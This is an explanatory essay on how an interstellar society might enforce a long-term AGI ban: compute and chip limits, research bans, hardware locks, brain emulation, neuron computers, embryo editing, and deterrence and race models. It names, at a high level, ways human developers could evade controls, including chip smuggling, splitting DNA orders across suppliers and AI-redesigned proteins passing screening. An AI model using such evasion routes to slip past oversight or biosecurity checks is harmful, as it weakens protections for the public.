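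About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely write a coherent paragraph. A limit of eight H100 chips would also have blocked only about half. Nine of the innovations were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so the experiments needed negligible computation, although some required many chips at once.

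Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 1/250 of the MIRI agreement's lower limit. The 16 H100s that anyone may own under the agreement could repeat all the experiments involved in about 42 minutes.

These estimates leave out unpublished failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, so the innovations took more compute than estimated. But researchers under a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that they could test with little of it. Barnett also found that the compute behind new innovations was growing by about 2.5 times a year, so a cap might block more future innovations. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

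For this reason, the MIRI agreement also restricts research on better ways to train general AI systems, ways to spread training over many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in chip manufacturing. It needs to cover chips because the computing power that a dollar buys has grown around 1.3-fold a year. If that continued for 20 years, the power of 16 H100s would cost about $2,600 instead of $500,000, and hobbyists could easily exceed the limit.

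Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce a research ban because few people can do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview these researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that do similar research. Monitoring a broader group would involve far more people. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

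A research ban that worked well for 30 years would be much harder to sustain for 300. The 2024 study behind the lowest of Barnett's figures estimated that the transformer alone made training 7.2 times as efficient. One invention of that size equals 86 years of progress at 2.3% a year. If the society's researchers made four such inventions in 300 years, an AGI that took 10²⁷ FLOP to train at the start would take less than 10²⁴ by the end, even without any smaller improvements.

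Some useful ideas would also come from outside the forbidden fields. Byte-pair encoding, one of the innovations in Barnett's study, began as a method of compressing files and is now a common way of dividing text into pieces for a language model. The MIRI agreement permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and robotics for specific tasks, and the poster assumes that every technology except AGI keeps advancing. Over 300 years, statisticians, neuroscientists and chip designers would probably find many things that an AGI developer could use.

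A failure to control research would be close to permanent. Barnett's *The Closing Window* rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but the failure of chip monitoring as reversible. A society could try to slow rediscovery by leaving AI research out of the archives it gives to settlers. But then the colony's inspectors would not recognise the research either, unless a few of them preserved that knowledge in secret for generations. Restrictions on human researchers also fail if software can do the research, so this measure depends on the ban's other rules outlawing such software.

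### What happens when the stock of chips grows

Even if research stops completely, a larger stock of chips makes it easier to break the ban quickly. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled this for two countries that agree to stop improving AI. One country leads by six months, and the compute in both keeps doubling every six months.

If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it catches up with the halted leader after 12 months. This is longer than the original lead because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs only 8.6 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.7 months, although the gap in ability between the two countries' AI has not changed.

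The leader has the catch-up time, w months, to detect the secret project and respond. If monitors would discover such a project at an average rate of m times per month, the chance of discovering it in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, m must be at least ξ/w, where ξ measures the temptation to cheat.

In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383. Neither country will pay for m above 0.0556, because monitoring would cost more than it gains from cooperating. The agreement can therefore hold only while w is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.9 months, and w falls below that after 18.9 months. If monitoring were half the price, cooperation could last until month 31.8, but if it were twice the price, cooperation could not begin.

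The payoffs are invented for illustration, so the 18.9 months is not a forecast. In the model, a halt on training is less stable if factories keep adding chips. The catch-up time shrinks only because compute grows, so a limit on the total stock of chips would keep it from shrinking. The MIRI agreement lets its council cap yearly production for much the same reason. During a ban that lasts centuries, even constant yearly production could build up too large a stock if old chips stayed in use.

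Delays in responding also reduce the time available. In Gan's example, a delay of more than about 5.1 months makes cooperation impossible from the first day. This is a problem for an interstellar society, because a signal from even the nearest neighbouring star takes years.

The second problem is that the countries in Gan's model need only a modest chance of catching a cheat. At the start, a 32% chance is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That may be acceptable when two careful governments weigh the same gains and losses, but a society with many developers has to expect that some will misjudge the odds or not care about them.

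### The human brain as a benchmark

A compute limit also has to account for the human brain, the most efficient general intelligence we know of, which runs on 20 watts. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so 30 years of learning at that rate takes roughly 10²⁴ FLOP, which happens to be the upper limit in the MIRI agreement.

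The estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith's figures for the brain's processing range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so 30 years of learning would take roughly 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. A developer would have to find some substitute for that process.

Still, the brain shows that a general intelligence can exist on this budget, and nothing suggests that its design is the most efficient possible. Scher and colleagues note that today's AI models need much more data than people do, and take this as a sign that much better algorithms exist. In the example above, the fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would only bring AI to about the brain's level. A society that wants a permanent compute limit should therefore set it below 10²⁴ FLOP, preferably well below.

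Power use would not reveal such an AGI. An H100 already matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed and uses about 700 watts, less than an electric kettle. If engineers approached the brain's efficiency, an AGI would use about as much power as a light bulb.

### A few licensed factories

The society could try to let only a few factories make powerful chips, as now. Barnett recommends that governments keep the supply chain concentrated, and thinks this is considerably easier than finding chips after they are sold. Concentration also slows down anyone who starts from nothing. Scher and colleagues think that if governments dismantled existing chips and factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for superintelligence.

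Distance makes a single chip supplier impractical. Accelerating one kilogram to a tenth of light speed takes at least 125 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $12.5 million, not counting wasted energy or braking. At that speed, a delivery takes 40 years to travel four light-years. Colonies might import their first chips but would then want their own factories. A society of 100 systems would probably have about 100 factories, each under a local government that might one day want an AGI.

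Within one system, licensing could work well as long as an AGI needs a lot of compute, but a level of smuggling that inspectors could tolerate at first would be disastrous if that requirement fell far enough. If a factory made chips equivalent to a million H100s each year and smugglers diverted one in every thousand, the 1,000 chips stolen in a year would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. If better methods reduced the requirement to 10²⁴ FLOP, the same chips would need about 12 days.

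The other danger is a new way of making chips that does not need a huge factory. Barnett considers this unlikely in the near term, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Three hundred years is long enough for many to mature, especially in a society that can repair a starship far from any supplier. Licensing therefore depends on a successful ban on research into chip manufacturing.

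### Chips that block forbidden work

Factories could also build the rules into the chips, and Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do this. Servers at known locations could verify roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. A secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it, could record what the chip does or control which others it connects to. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

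A simpler method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Running a finished model requires much less communication than training one on many chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. People could still use such a group to answer questions, but it would contribute very little to a large training run.

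Most of these mechanisms still need years of development, and all of them must withstand tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time. An owner who extracts the secret key a chip uses to prove its location can make the chip appear to be anywhere. Slow links work because current training methods need a lot of communication, and researchers are already finding methods that need less. A rule built into hardware can't easily adapt to methods invented after the chip was made.

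Scher and colleagues mention a stronger version, in which chips stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences. This version would fail safely, because the chips would shut down if the inspectorate collapsed. But someone local would have to issue the licences, because a licence from Earth would be based on reports 60 years old by the time it reached a colony 30 light-years away. A disaster that interrupted the licences could also shut down a colony's hospitals and life support.

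Locks would catch careless or impatient developers and make a large secret project more expensive. They would do little against a colonial government that controls its own factory, which could make chips without locks.

### Deliberately weak computers

The most drastic option is to make all computers too weak to produce an AGI. A developer willing to work for 30 years will stay below 10²⁴ FLOP only if all its machines together perform less than about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the speed of one H100. For a developer willing to work for 300 years, the limit is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

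Each computer has to be far weaker than this, because people can connect many of them. If a million people secretly pooled computers of 10¹² FLOP/s each, about as fast as a modern phone or laptop, they would have 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in total and pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under 12 days. With computers of only 10⁹ FLOP/s, like a home computer from around 2000, the same million people would need about 32 years, even with perfect connections between the machines. A limit near 10⁹ FLOP/s per computer would be fairly robust, unless AGI needed much less compute than a brain.

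Flying a starship may not take much more. Voyager 1 has only about 70 kilobytes of computer memory. But designing a starship may require supercomputers. The fastest of these already performed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in the mid-2020s, enough to do the brain's 30 years of computation in under 12 days. Without such machines, engineers would have to build and test more prototypes, which would be slower and more expensive, though they would have 300 years to do it.

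As a compromise, the society could keep a few supercomputers at closely guarded sites near the Sun and give everyone else weak machines. Colonists could send their design problems by radio and receive the answers years later, which is still much quicker than waiting for a shipment of chips. They would have to handle urgent problems, such as a new disease, with the machines they had.

Allowing only weak computers is the only hardware measure here that might still work after large improvements in algorithms, and it suits a setting where people still fly ships and make decisions themselves. It is also the measure people would most easily resent. A colony that built ordinary 2020s computers would gain an advantage in nearly every industry, even if it had no interest in AGI, and its neighbours would want to follow. The limit also wouldn't stop a developer who used living brain tissue instead of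 chips.

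## Controlling the biological routes

A developer could take a biological route to AGI by copying a human brain into a computer, growing a computer from living neurons, or using genetics to produce brains of much greater ability. Each route starts from a design that already works, so a ban on AI research would hardly slow it. Only the copied brain needs powerful digital hardware, so for the other two routes the enforcer has to watch laboratories and fertility clinics.

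### Brain emulation

To count as an emulation, a model must reproduce both a brain's behaviour and the processes inside it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. An accurate emulation of a capable engineer should do the engineer's work equally well, so it would count as an AGI, and its makers could build it without knowing how intelligence works.

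Researchers first record the activity of neurons in the living brain to learn how they respond to signals. After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, where neurons pass signals to each other. People then correct the software's mistakes. Programmers then build a model with the same wiring, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and connect it to a robot or a simulated body.

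By 2026, researchers had finished maps of this kind only for very small animals.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map of individual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system, about ten times |
| Young zebrafish | about 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | about 166,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.2% of the brain |
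| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

In September 2026, Google and its partners published a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map so far. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, mapping a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour.

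Better software and microscopes are quickly reducing this labour. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that human corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, written by a contributor to the emulation report, now suggests that about five years and $100 million would be enough, and expects a human emulation within the next few decades. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a similar date.

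Working brain models lag behind brain maps. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a virtual body, which walked and groomed itself. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new link to the body. The virtual fly also cannot form memories, and a human emulation with the same defect could not learn a job. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) attributes the defect to the model's lack of rules for changing its connections.

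Much larger models exist, but they don't copy any individual's brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulated mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. An earlier Japanese team used 68 billion simulated neurons to model a human cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons. Both teams worked from general anatomical data because nobody had a complete wiring map.

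Nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely difficult in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and chemistry, which nobody can do reliably. Researchers also don't know how much detail an emulation needs, such as whether it must include hormones or the brain's supporting cells. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on these problems, so progress could be much faster. A writer should probably assume that someone solves them within 300 years.

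### Scanners and large computers

An enforcer can look for the computer that runs an emulation or for the equipment that scans the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each neuron in a mouse emulation takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons take the same, a human emulation running at normal speed would take 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 26 to 340 H100s, and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a newer chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so it would take about 4,500 to 9,000 of them to hold one human emulation.

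An emulation needs so much memory that, with chips like these, it would be much easier to find than its speed would suggest. But a developer could combine a few processors with a lot of cheap memory and accept a slower emulation. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI agreement allows outside monitored sites, could in principle run one at about 5% to 60% of normal speed. The society would therefore have to limit memory as well as FLOP/s. A limit on training wouldn't apply, because nobody has to train an emulation. Limiting every computer to 10⁹ FLOP/s, the most drastic of the hardware measures, would also work, since one emulation would need at least 26 million such machines.

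Scanning a human brain would be hard to hide with present methods. The Wellcome plan for a mouse brain called for 20 electron microscopes running for five years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one in the same time would take 48,000 microscopes. Faster scanners would make the project much less conspicuous. An Asian and Australian collaboration already uses X-rays to image a cubic millimetre of brain a minute. At that rate it could cover a human brain in a little over two years, though the images are too coarse to show synapses. The society could require a licence for every scanner that can show them. Hospital scanners can't, so patients would lose little, but neuroscientists would lose one of their main tools.

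Distance helps the enforcer at this stage. The raw images of one human brain would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Sending them over an interstellar link at 390 million bits per second would take more than a million years, so a developer has to process the scan in the same star system as the scanner. The finished emulation, at 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, would take only 10 to 20 months to send. Once one colony has made an emulation, scanner controls can't keep it out of the others, which have to rely on controlling computers.

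### Computers grown from living neurons

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, sells the CL1, a device with about 200,000 living human neurons on a silicon chip. Laboratories can make stem cells from an adult's skin or blood, then turn them into neurons over roughly 90 days. The chip's electrodes send information to the neurons as electrical pulses and read the pulses the neurons produce. Software translates those pulses into actions, such as moving a paddle, and sends feedback to the neurons, which change their connections in response.

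In 2022 the company's researchers taught a culture of 800,000 neurons to play the simple video game Pong. The CL1 costs $35,000 and can run the shooting game Doom, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. In December 2026 Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri* reported that researchers in Nebraska had trained a CL1 to play the racing game Mario Kart. In an unpublished follow-up, the CL1 still remembered the game after learning other tasks.

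Getting neurons to learn even an easy task is laborious. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures of neurons steer through a small simulated grid by following something like a smell. They tried about 1,300 ways of sending signals in and reading them out, over 4,000 hours, and found 12 that produced consistent learning. The neurons did significantly better with those 12 than a standard learning program given the same amount of practice. This is an advantage in learning from little experience, but the task is far simpler than intellectual work.

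The devices are also tiny compared with a brain. A rack of 20 has been running in Singapore since August 2026 and a site in Melbourne has 120, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). Together they hold about 28 million neurons, fewer than a mouse brain has. iDNES.cz's *Firma staví datacentra z živých lidských mozkových buněk. Teoreticky mají spoustu výhod* reports plans to expand the Singapore site to 1,000 units, or 200 million neurons. Matching a human brain's 86 billion would take 430,000 units, which would cost about $15 billion at the current price. The neurons live for only about six months, and the units would still be separate cultures with nothing like a brain's internal wiring.

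Organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of tissue grown from stem cells, are closer to a brain's structure. But without blood vessels, oxygen reaches only the outer fraction of a millimetre, and cells deeper inside die. A developer would need to grow working blood vessels or use an animal's. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes mice whose cortex, the brain's outer layer, grew from human-derived cells, which is a modest precedent for the second option. A brain without a body would also need senses and years of teaching.

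Controlling the cells looks hopeless in the long run, because everyone carries the raw material. An enforcer could register stem-cell lines and restrict their sale, but a competent laboratory could make its own. Life support is easier to control, because a brain-sized piece of tissue needs pumps, oxygen, nutrients and protection from infection for decades. Hospitals that grow replacement organs would have similar equipment, so inspectors would need to check what was growing in it.

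The law could limit how many neurons anyone may connect outside a body. A limit of 70 million, the number in a mouse brain, would allow 350 linked CL1s. The limit should be far below the human total of 86 billion, because 69 billion of those neurons are in the cerebellum, and a developer might manage without most of them. The cortex has only about 16 billion. Neuron counts are also a crude measure of ability, since elephants have about 257 billion.

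Customers can already run programs on living neurons remotely through Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud*, without owning a laboratory. Inspectors would therefore have to ask the operator who was training the tissue and for what purpose, as they would at a data centre.

### Copying and speed

An emulation is much more dangerous to the ban than a grown brain of equal ability, because its owner can copy it and run it faster on better hardware. A colony that runs 1,000 copies of an emulated chip designer at ten times human speed gets 10,000 years of design work every year. To match that with living brains that think at human speed, it would have to grow and teach 10,000 of them.

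The measures in the MIRI agreement would miss living tissue, but it develops slowly, which gives inspectors more time. A grown brain might take 20 years to develop and learn, as a person does, before it can do much work. If inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a hidden project each year, they have an 88% chance of finding the brain in that time, but less than a 3% chance of finding a digital training run that lasts three months.

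A living brain also can't be transmitted by radio. To leave, it would have to spend decades on a starship with its life support. It has no backup unless someone scans it, and a scan would turn the grown brain into an emulation. This is another reason to license scanners, even if the society is mainly worried about tissue.

Exempting emulations from a complete ban on AGI would permit the fast, copyable workers that many developers want. Some people might still ask for an exemption, arguing that emulations would think like the people they came from. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on LessWrong, examines the hope that emulations could provide more trusted human thinking during the development of superintelligence. That use of emulations might appeal to a society that allowed some AGIs.

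### Engineered and bred brains

A developer could also try to produce people far more intelligent than anyone alive. The developer would first have to find which genetic differences affect intelligence, then edit embryos or choose among a couple's embryos, have a clinic implant them, and wait about 20 years for the children to grow up. Scientists can already do some of the laboratory work. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. But intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, each with a very small effect, and nobody knows how to combine them to make a mind outside the human range.

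Selective breeding could raise a group's intelligence without a laboratory. The standard equation is R = h²S, where R is the average gain per generation, S is how far the chosen parents exceed their group's average, and h² is the share of the variation that parents pass on to their children. If h² is 0.4 and the chosen parents average 15 IQ points above their group, the gain is 6 points per generation, or 72 points over the 12 generations that fit into 300 years. The gains would probably shrink well before then, and few groups would accept control over who has children for that long, though an isolated colony with fanatical founders might.

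Neither method offers much to a company that wants a return within a decade. The larger risk to the ban is probably indirect, because a few hundred exceptionally able people could do the AI research the society is trying to prevent.

### Why DNA screening is a poor fit

Laboratories that want custom DNA often order it from specialist suppliers, who build it chemically from a sequence the customer sends. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the screening of these orders to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the purpose of the order before deciding whether to fill it (Gammack, *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

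Until recently, American suppliers screened DNA orders voluntarily. Under a US policy of 5 November 2026, scientists with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that the policy also covers benchtop machines, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 but does not cover privately funded laboratories.

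Even for pathogens, screening has gaps. The biologist Kevin Esvelt, quoted by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, warns that someone could buy many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in which some proteins redesigned by AI got past the screening software in computer tests. Screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. One careless supplier can also make the other suppliers' screening ineffective, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China.

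Screening DNA orders works as well as it does because few people have a good reason to order smallpox genes. Most variants that affect intelligence are common in healthy people, so a supplier that flagged them all would hold up a great deal of medical research. An embryo editor may change only single letters of DNA, and a clinic that selects among a couple's existing embryos doesn't order synthetic DNA. Screening would be more useful against a known design. For example, if an enforcer seized an artificial chromosome built to enlarge the brain, suppliers could add its sequence to their lists and block further orders.

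Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling in the American market. Interstellar colonies would have no such incentive, because they would send DNA sequences by radio instead of shipping DNA. Each colony would therefore need its own inspectors and locked machines.

Fertility clinics are a better place to look for engineered children. Inspectors could license clinics, count embryos and compare each newborn's genome with the parents'. A child normally has only several dozen new mutations, so hundreds of useful variants that neither parent carries would reveal editing. The test wouldn't reveal embryo selection, because a selected embryo inherits its useful variants from its parents. It would also require the state to sequence every family, and would miss children whose parents avoided clinics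 or used an artificial womb in secret.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In 2018, news broke that a woman had given birth to twin girls from embryos edited by the Chinese scientist He Jiankui. A third gene-edited child was later born to another couple. He Jiankui said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV. The news shocked scientists around the world, who knew little about the safety or long-term effects of such changes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for deceiving medical authorities.

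The case is a small-scale model of a breach. Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni* quotes Benjamin Hurlbut, an academic who has known He Jiankui for years, as saying that the editing wasn't technically complex. Other scientists could have done it but held back mainly because they agreed that nobody should. That agreement failed because one person ignored it. The authorities then punished him but could not undo the births.

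The response may still have deterred others. *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) calls He Jiankui the only researcher known to have engineered human embryos for implantation. This is encouraging, but a secret case would not appear in the record. Editing embryos has also offered very little profit so far, while an AGI would offer far more.

China tightened its rules after 2018, yet McCarthy reports that a girl died in 2025 in a gene-editing trial at a leading Shanghai hospital. The trial treated a living child and did not involve embryos. The hospital's ethics board concluded that the treatment had caused her death, but the penalties were minor. Neither the doctors nor their institutions made the death public, and journalists revealed it in 2026. An interstellar enforcer that relied on colonies to report their own breaches would face the same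 problem.

He Jiankui is free and editing genes again, in mice. A sponsor he won't name pays for his flat and bodyguard, and he says a state-funded academy has offered him a job. He says any scientist who edits embryos to raise intelligence should go to prison, and he cites a Chinese survey that found strong support for editing to prevent disease but not to raise intelligence. A society that followed those preferences would have many clinics able to do both kinds of editing, so inspectors would have to judge each edit by its purpose.

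### Hard cases for the definition

A test of human-level intellectual ability can't separate a biological AGI from a person, because any capable adult would also pass it. The ban therefore has to depend on whether somebody engineered the system, which is hard to decide when the system is biological.

A brain grown in a vat is the easiest case. Someone designed the project, built the life support and chose what the brain would learn, so it is an AGI if it can do the work. But a newly grown brain may know no more than a newborn baby, and no ability test would identify it as an AGI for years. The neuron limit would let inspectors act earlier. Lawmakers would need an exception for a brain that doctors had kept alive after an accident, and could base it on the patient's earlier life as a person.

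The same approach gives absurd results for enhanced children. Treating anyone with edited genes as an engineered system would make the three children from He Jiankui's experiment AGIs once they became capable adults, while exempting all editing would let developers produce geniuses without limit. Lawmakers could forbid only children whose abilities exceed the natural human range, but nobody would know until the child grew up, and an unedited prodigy might exceed it too. A better rule would punish the clinic for forbidden editing and treat the child as an ordinary person. The society would then have to accept that a few enhanced people might exist despite the ban. It would also face a moral question, as well as a legal one, about what it may do to a mind that someone made.

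A person with half a brain replaced is harder to classify, because no single operation clearly turns a patient into an AGI. Suppose a patient with a degenerative disease gets electronic replacements for 1% of the brain each year. Half the brain is electronic after 50 years, and all of it is after 100. The patient may feel like the same person throughout, but the result is an emulation that someone could copy.

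The most workable place to draw the line is where someone could store the whole mind and start it again elsewhere. If half of a person's brain were electronic, nobody could copy the person without scanning the living half, and the living half would also limit how fast the electronic half could usefully think. If the whole brain were electronic, copying the person would only require transferring a file. A developer would then keep 1% of the tissue alive and claim that the machine was still a patient, so the law would need to cap replacement well below 100% and require implants that block the export of their contents. Doctors would have to turn away some patients whom one more operation could save.

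## Getting competing developers to comply

Chip limits, scanner licences and clinic inspections depend on people who might want AGI themselves. A company can hide an AGI project from its government, and a government can run one without telling its own inspectors. The society has to make obeying the ban a better choice than breaking it, or persuade people to obey it anyway.

### When breaking the ban pays

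Let G be what a developer expects to gain by breaking the ban, F the cost of the punishment, and q the chance that an enforcer catches the developer and carries the punishment out. A developer who cares only about expected profit complies if

qF > G.

G may be enormous. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts of AI, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. Suppose a firm could keep 1% of that for one year, or $400 billion, and the enforcer has a 20% chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $2 trillion to deter it. But a firm worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so a larger fine would deter it no further. Even if the enforcer also confiscated the gain, it would have to catch about 89% of such firms to make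 cheating unprofitable.

The threat of prison deters people who could escape penalties on their company by letting it go bankrupt. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, part of a commentary on a draft treaty, suggests that countries could extend the law on crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. It also quotes David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a leading model. While so few people have that skill, threats against individuals could reach nearly all of them, but after 300 years of better methods and teaching, far more people would probably have it.

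Punishment also has to come before a project succeeds, because an AGI might make its owner too rich or too well defended to punish. So q should count only the projects that an enforcer stops in time, which is harder if light delay separates the enforcer from the developer's star system. G should also include the benefit of not falling behind. A developer who expects rivals to cheat will want an AGI to keep up with them, even if it would prefer that nobody had one.

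### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the risks that developers take. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

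A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and all teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected benefit is εse/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team already had a 1 in n chance of winning and its AI is now ε more likely to fail. The two are equal at s = µ/(en), which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of a disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

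Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everybody's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity (e = 1):

| Teams | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
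| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. With 20 teams, no information and µ = 1, the risk is 95%. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the no-information case, halving enmity cuts the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams and from 50% to zero for two. Surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak gambles by cutting safety, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Extra teams reduce the risk only when teams know just their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

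The model leaves out the option not to race, which is the most important choice for a ban. Even a safe AGI would violate the ban. The model's findings about the number of competitors and the hostility between them still apply, and the poster's society, with its many competing groups, looks bad on both counts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing technology and building trust.

Inspectors have to find out what everyone is doing, but they could publish whether each site obeys the ban and keep quiet about how close anyone is to an AGI. That could make inspection compatible with the paper's result about knowledge, because learning that a rival has no project is quite different from learning that it is six months ahead.

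### How quickly one colony could pull ahead

Assume that 100 colonies have equal economies, which all grow 3% a year. One colony breaks the ban, and its AGI raises growth to 30%. It equals the other 99 combined when

1.30ᵗ = 99 × 1.03ᵗ, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.30 / 1.03) ≈ 20 years.

By then its economy is about 178 times its original size, while each of the others has grown by less than 80%. The answer depends heavily on the assumed growth rate:

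| Growth with an AGI (assumed) | Years to equal the other 99 colonies |
|---|---|
| 5% | 239 |
| 10% | 70 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 100% | 7 |

No large economy has grown by 30% a year for 20 years. To grow that fast, a colony would have to double its mines, factories and power stations every 2.6 years, and even an AGI that can design a factory in an hour needs time to build it. Some forecasters expect even faster growth, though. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a United States growing at 150% a year and a China growing at 100%. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese output rises ninefold in ten years.

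The energy available in a single star system would limit the colony's growth, but only long after the colony had overtaken everyone else. Suppose it starts with 10 trillion watts, about half of what humanity uses today, and its energy use grows as fast as its economy. After 20 years it would need 1.8 × 10¹⁵ watts, about 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the waste heat would warm an Earth-like planet by roughly 1°C. After 30 years the warming would be about 13°C, so heavy industry would have to move into space. The colony would need the entire output of a Sun-like star after about 119 years, or of a red dwarf a thousandth as bright after about 93.

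Distance protects the other colonies better, because shipping goods between stars is so expensive that a rich colony could not put its neighbours' factories out of business. Commercial pressure to break the ban should therefore be strongest among firms and states in the same system. Between systems, the main fear would be military. At the start, accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to a tenth of light speed would take the colony's entire energy supply for 17 months, even with perfect efficiency, but twenty years later it would take only three days' supply.

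### Treaties and sanctions

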